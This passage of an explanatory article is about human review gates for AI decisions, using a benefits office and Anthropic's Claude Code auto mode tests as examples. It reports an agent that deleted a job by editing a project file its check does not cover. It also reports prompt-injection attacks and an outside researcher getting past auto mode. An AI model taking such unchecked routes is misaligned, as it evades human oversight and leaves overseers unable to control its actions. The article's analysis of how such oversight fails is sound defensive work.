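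Ji and colleagues caution that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. They ran the test in April, before the company strengthened the check, and relied mainly on an AI model to judge which actions were safe. But part of the failure came from the design, because in 37% of the changes the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the command for cancelling a job was missing, for instance, the agent could delete the job from the file that listed it. A gate has to cover every route to the outcome. If a benefits office reviewed every refusal letter but its software could also end a claim by changing a status field, some claims could end without review.

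In an August 2026 post on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

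A firm commissioned by Anthropic had tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so there was almost nothing for the check to prevent in that test. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode later that month in most of a small number of attempts. Crosley advises isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access.

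Auto mode is probably an improvement for people who approve nearly everything. But Anthropic's experiment did not compare it with the alternative a benefits office would want to consider, in which people review a few well-chosen actions and have time to examine each one.

### How a gate's own data can mislead

An office that retrains its AI should use only cases whose answers someone has established independently. If it trained on its reviewers' decisions instead, it would be treating every approval as proof that the AI was right. Reviewer B from the first example approved 140 wrong decisions and overturned 294 correct ones. In the training data, those 140 errors would be labelled "correct", and 83% of the decisions labelled "wrong" would have been right. If B had approved everything unread, the AI would appear perfect, and the office might review even less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent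 Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people to make, which helps them keep their skills and provides training data.

Software can also treat approval of one action as permission for another. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

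An override quota forces reviewers to make errors once the AI's error rate falls below the quota. Suppose a manager, worried about rubber-stamping, requires every reviewer to override at least 3% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 1% of 10,000 decisions, even a reviewer who finds all 100 errors has to overturn 200 correct decisions to reach the required 300. Reviewer B, with an override rate of 3.54%, would meet the quota while missing 70% of the errors.

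A threshold tuned only on reviewed cases can look better than it is, because each time the office raises the threshold, it stops seeing the errors it newly lets through. Anthropic's test set has a similar limitation. Its 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set left out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier's quick first decision, and the set is small enough that chance alone would allow a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

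Old test results can mislead an office when it changes its model, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of doubled wages but only 20% of cases where the AI confuses two people with the same name.

| In 10,000 decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled wages | 150 | 20 |
| Confused names | 50 | 80 |
| All errors | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 145 | 34 |
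| Errors missed | 55 | 66 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but more of them get past the gate. If the office had assumed its old detection rate of 72.5% still applied, it would have expected to miss about 28 errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating tests of how much text a model can handle after any important change to the model, workload or surrounding software, keeping the old cases and adding new ones suited to the change. The same practice would suit tests of reviewers.

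### Trying a new gate before relying on it

Before comparing a new gate with the old one, the office should confirm that the new gate can stop a decision. Someone can reject a case in a test copy of the system and check whether the letter still goes out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes two failures that an organisation could have missed: scripts could bypass an approval queue when components were missing, and a safeguard stopped working because the computer lacked a program it needed.

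The office can compare the old and new gates by assigning individual files to them at random if the change affects only the file on the screen, as a new warning does. But if the office stops reviewing half of its renewals, caseworkers have more time for every other file, so files under the old procedure benefit too. In that case, the office could use the old gate on some days and the new one on others, in random order. If a backlog carries over from one day to the next, randomizing by week would be better.

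On both kinds of day, a colleague works out the right answers for a random sample of finished decisions, including those that no reviewer saw. The office then adds up the costs of missed errors, wrong overrides, reviewer time and delay. A software company can run this kind of trial by choosing at random which accounts get a new setting first. Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions, described earlier, did not use random assignment.

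*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving an AI more freedom one type of action at a time, and deciding beforehand what result would justify the next step and what failure would rule it out. In the benefits office, good results on renewals would therefore not count as evidence about new claims. The record should include proposals that people rejected, changed or abandoned, as well as those that went ahead.

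The office should also decide before the trial starts what results would make it reverse the change, because bad results are easy to explain away later. Suppose it wants to stop reviewing renewals and will accept an error rate of 0.9%. It plans to check 500 random renewals that went out unreviewed, and to restore full review as soon as it finds a tenth error. The chance of finding ten errors is about 2% if the true rate is 0.9%, and about 93% if it is 3%. The office can look at the count every day without causing extra false alarms, because the count never goes down. The trial would still miss a true rate of 2% nearly half the time, so random checks have to continue afterward.

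A limit on the number of errors isn't enough when one mistake can do great harm. The office might also restore full review if a single wrongful decision puts someone at risk of eviction, or if any file waits more than five days. It should name the person who can order the return to full review and keep enough trained reviewers to carry it out.

If the office repairs the AI or its automated check during the trial, it needs test cases that the people making the repair have not seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, which shared attacks that had got past auto mode and then retested the strengthened check on a separate set. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which a retest of only the earlier failures would not have shown.
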